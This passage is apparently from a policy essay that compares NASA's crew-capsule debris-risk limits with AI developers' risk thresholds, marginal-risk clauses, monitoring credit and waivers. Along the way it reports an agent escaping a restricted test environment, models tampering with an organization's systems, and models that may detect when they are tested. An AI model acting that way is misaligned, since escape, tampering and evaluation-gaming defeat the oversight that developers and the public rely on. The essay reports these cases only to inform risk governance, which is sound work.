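A piece of debris is as likely to hit a weak tile as a strong one of the same size beside it, but people attacking an AI system look for its weaknesses. Suppose a capsule and an AI system each have ten equally exposed weaknesses, and engineers repair nine in each. The capsule's risk from these weaknesses falls by 90%, but the AI system's risk may hardly fall if attackers can find the tenth and tell each other about it.

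Attackers can also keep trying. A method that gets past a safeguard only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The Bumper program can add up a capsule's expected failures by area because the particles are not aimed. An estimate of AI misuse has to include people who choose where to attack and change their methods when a developer improves its defences. A safeguard that works this year may therefore fail against next year's attacks, while a shield that stops a 4 mm particle will continue to do so.

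An AI developer also changes the conditions its models operate in, while one capsule adds very little to the debris it flies through. A new AI model can give attackers new abilities and push rivals to release sooner, but it can also help defenders. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026) describes a wave of disclosures that some people call "Black October". AI systems had found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure, and engineers were trying to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Ball works for OpenAI, which has an interest in stressing the benefits of AI, but the example shows why developers can't assume that conditions will stay the same after a release.

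The largest difference is that NASA's debris model is based on decades of measurements, while nobody has an agreed equivalent for the number and skill of attackers, or for the behaviour of an AI model that may detect when it is being tested. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues still considered estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable".

Better access to a company's data has not solved this problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems can improve their successors with little human help, safety work may not keep up. METR saw extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid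 helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the assessment, just as they can't check NASA's figure of 1 in 276 without knowing its inputs.

AI risk assessments often use words where NASA used numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the chance of its models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions as "very low", and in August it changed the rating to "low" because of the security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The size of that change is hard to judge, because "low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another. A number would be more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. NASA had measurements to work from, and an update to its debris model still halved the expected damage to a simple cube.

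### How current AI limits treat the surroundings

Most limits that AI developers set for themselves concern capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls these capability thresholds a proxy for risk because they do not give the likelihood or severity of the harm.

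A capability threshold is like a shield's ballistic limit, which engineers can test directly but have to combine with the debris flux to calculate risk. Koessler and colleagues recommended that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the ways a capability could lead to harm, and then set its capability threshold where the modelled risk becomes too high. They said it should rely mainly on the capability threshold for everyday decisions, because the threshold is easier to evaluate, and use the risk estimate to inform those decisions but not determine them.

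Conditions outside the AI system matter when the company models how harm could occur. If attackers become more skilled, the same capability creates more risk, and the threshold should become stricter. However, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Progress since then looks limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on expressing its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers.

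The European Union lets companies choose their own criteria. Those that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to specifying what makes a systemic risk acceptable and to using those criteria to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. The commitment covers risks "stemming from the model" (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). That phrase seems to exclude the danger from other companies' models, but it doesn't settle how to count an attack that needs both a capable model and a skilled attacker. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also includes a principle of contextual risk assessment, which extends the assessment to the systems people build with the model.

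The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

Many AI developers now assess marginal risk, the difference in risk compared with a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with the practice in mature industries, which check whether a system meets a predefined standard against a stable baseline. It also criticizes AI companies for using marginal risk inconsistently. If the baseline includes every model that attackers can already use, one company's dangerous release lowers the marginal risk of everyone else's next release.

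The safety policies of three leading developers made this kind of allowance in 2025. OpenAI's policy let the company reduce its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic, at least, has since revised its policy.

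These marginal-risk clauses resemble NASA's decision to judge a capsule separately from the debris around it. But when NASA adopted a new debris model, a capsule had to be tougher to reach the same risk figure, whereas these clauses can justify weaker protection when the surroundings are more dangerous.

### A limit on the model alone

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go beyond them until they understand their models and can monitor them better, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, without accounting for the model's surroundings, and a lower score means better predictions.

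A developer can always meet a limit on AI capability by training a weaker model, whatever attackers or rivals do. These outside threats, like debris for a crew vehicle, therefore don't affect whether a developer can meet the limit, but they still matter when someone has to choose it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But OpenAI has not said where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

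A small error in setting the limit could allow or forbid a large increase in ability. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. As the score fell by about a fifth, the models progressed from fluent conversation to results on open problems in mathematics.

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. He considers the perplexity score an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains, be easy to game and encourage companies to rely more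 on the second stage.

This is like a limit on the thickness of a capsule's shield. Inspectors could easily check such a limit, and it might be worth having, but a company could comply while leaving a fuel tank exposed.

### Making a limit workable

The most useful lesson from NASA's conflicting assessments is to state the assumptions before calculating the risk. An AI developer could publish numbered versions of its threat model, the description of how harm might occur, listing how many attackers it assumes, how skilled they are, which other models they can use, and what its own system can access. When the developer changes the threat model, it would report the risk estimate under both the old and new versions. Readers could then see how much of a change in the estimate came from safer technology and how much from new assumptions.

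METR's example safety framework (2025) already has sections for safety margins, events that trigger a new assessment and a log of changes. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Listing such changes there makes them easy to find. But a passing result is hard to interpret if a company revises the limit, the threat model and the AI system at the same time.

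A system can cross a numeric limit without being very dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Similarly, a crew vehicle could miss NASA's requirement and still meet its looser safety threshold. A warning level is useful if a developer decides in advance what it will do when it reaches that level.

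Separate limits on the part of the risk a developer controls would let a regulator judge the company's safeguards without blaming it for every attacker. NASA set such a limit for the vehicle, at 1 in 200. This was fairly safe because NASA also kept a limit for the whole mission and took responsibility for the difference. No official has that role for AI, so if ten developers each stay within their own limits, the total risk can still be too high without anyone being responsible for noticing.

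This remedy would require someone to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the developers, as NASA divided a mission's risk among its phases. A government or group of governments could do that. An agreement among companies could also help, but someone outside them would have to check that they kept to it.

Developers also want credit for measures they take after release, such as monitoring how people use a model and blocking those who misuse it. The formula for inspecting a docked capsule applies with few changes. Monitoring removes a share of the risk equal to the share of harm that develops slowly enough to stop, times the chance of detecting it, times the chance of then preventing it. Detecting a data theft a week after it happens, for example, does not prevent it. Anthropic's August report accordingly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring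 after the event from measures that block an action.

The detection rate needs evidence, as Anthropic's search for security incidents shows. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. The first search had therefore caught 75% of the known cases, and a company that assumed it had caught them all would have overstated the benefit. Rules for this credit should require a measured detection rate and give no credit where monitoring is impossible, as when a developer has published a model's weights.

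If the risk still exceeds the limit, a named official could publicly accept the excess for a fixed period and give reasons. NASA promised to request a waiver openly if a capsule failed to meet the loss-of-crew limit of 1 in 270. A waiver leaves a record that others can challenge, which is better than adjusting the inputs until the result passes. But it would be weak protection at an AI company whose chief executive both signs the waiver and gains from releasing the model. GAO objected to a milder conflict of interest in the role of the program's safety officer at NASA.

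The threat model should come first because the other remedies depend on it. Without one, nobody can say which risk a developer controls, how much monitoring reduces it, or how far a waiver lets it exceed the limit.

### When an unattainable limit is right

If no design can meet a numeric limit, the limit may be flawed, or the activity may be too dangerous, in which case the limit is working as intended. The argument from debris doesn't distinguish between these cases. By referring to an "acceptable cost", it assumes that the developer will build something and considers only how safe it can be. A developer that can choose not to build can stay within the limit whatever the surroundings.

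A hostile environment is often a reason for more caution. If a new cloud of debris doubled the risk to a capsule, NASA would not make the crew safer by leaving the cloud out of its calculation. Similarly, an AI developer that expects skilled attackers to use its model as a weapon has a reason to withhold the model, even though the developer is not to blame for the attackers.

Exempting outside risk could also weaken limits gradually. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological weapon, with and without access to a model. Suppose 2% succeed with existing tools, and a rule allows each new model to raise that rate by up to 2 percentage points. The first model raises it to 4% and passes. That model then counts as an existing tool, so the next one may raise the rate to 6%. After five such models the rate is 12%, six times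 the original, although every release complied with the rule.

A fixed baseline would prevent this, because the second release would fail when compared with the original 2%. But it brings back the debris problem once a careless company releases a model that raises the rate to 12%. The rule would still forbid another company's model that would raise the rate only to 6% on its own, even though releasing it might then add almost no danger. No choice of baseline removes this conflict, so someone has to monitor the total risk as well as each addition.

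Companies also have reasons to find their own risks acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a threshold in advance can stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was tolerable, but they warn that a threshold also encourages low estimates. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a gate that relied on it would have rested on weak evidence.

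In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from its models' misalignment low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the strength of the safeguards. A more capable model could therefore raise the risk a good deal even if attackers and safeguards stayed the same. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions.

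The best reply to the objection is to keep two limits with different purposes. Many industries set an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that limit, a company must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues call this the ALARP framework, for "as low as reasonably practicable". NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 and its stricter targets had a similar structure.

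Under this arrangement, what developers can achieve affects the target but not the upper limit. A target such as 1 in 270, which NASA chose partly because its engineers thought they could do no better, may reasonably change as they learn more. The upper limit should depend on how much harm people are willing to tolerate. If no design can meet it, the developer should not proceed.

The drawback of this reply is that if a cautious company stops and a careless one continues, the public may face the same danger with fewer defences. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. That is a good argument for a common limit but a much weaker one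 for ignoring the limit, because every developer could use it, and all of them would then continue.

### Volunteers and the public

Astronauts are trained professionals who know that spaceflight can kill them, and they can refuse to fly. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one possible criterion for accepting a risk. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack could kill have not consented, and they can't avoid the danger by refusing to use AI.

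Regulators set much stricter limits for members of the public. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a person's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. A loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 270 over 210 days is about 0.64% per year, or 64 times the regulator's upper limit. A number that is reasonable for a capsule's crew therefore does not support a similar number in AI policy.

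The possible harm from AI is also much larger. A capsule carries up to four people on a station mission, so a 1 in 270 chance of losing all of them means about 0.015 expected deaths. The same chance of an event that kills a million people means about 3,700 expected deaths. Many people would want an even lower probability than this comparison implies, because a society that recovers from many small disasters may not recover from a very large one.

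The difference also affects who may accept a risk above the limit. NASA could decide to fly with a known risk because it answered to Congress and its astronauts had agreed to go. An AI company's managers can accept a risk to their own business, but they have no similar authority to accept one for strangers. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, and the same reasoning would apply to waiving them.
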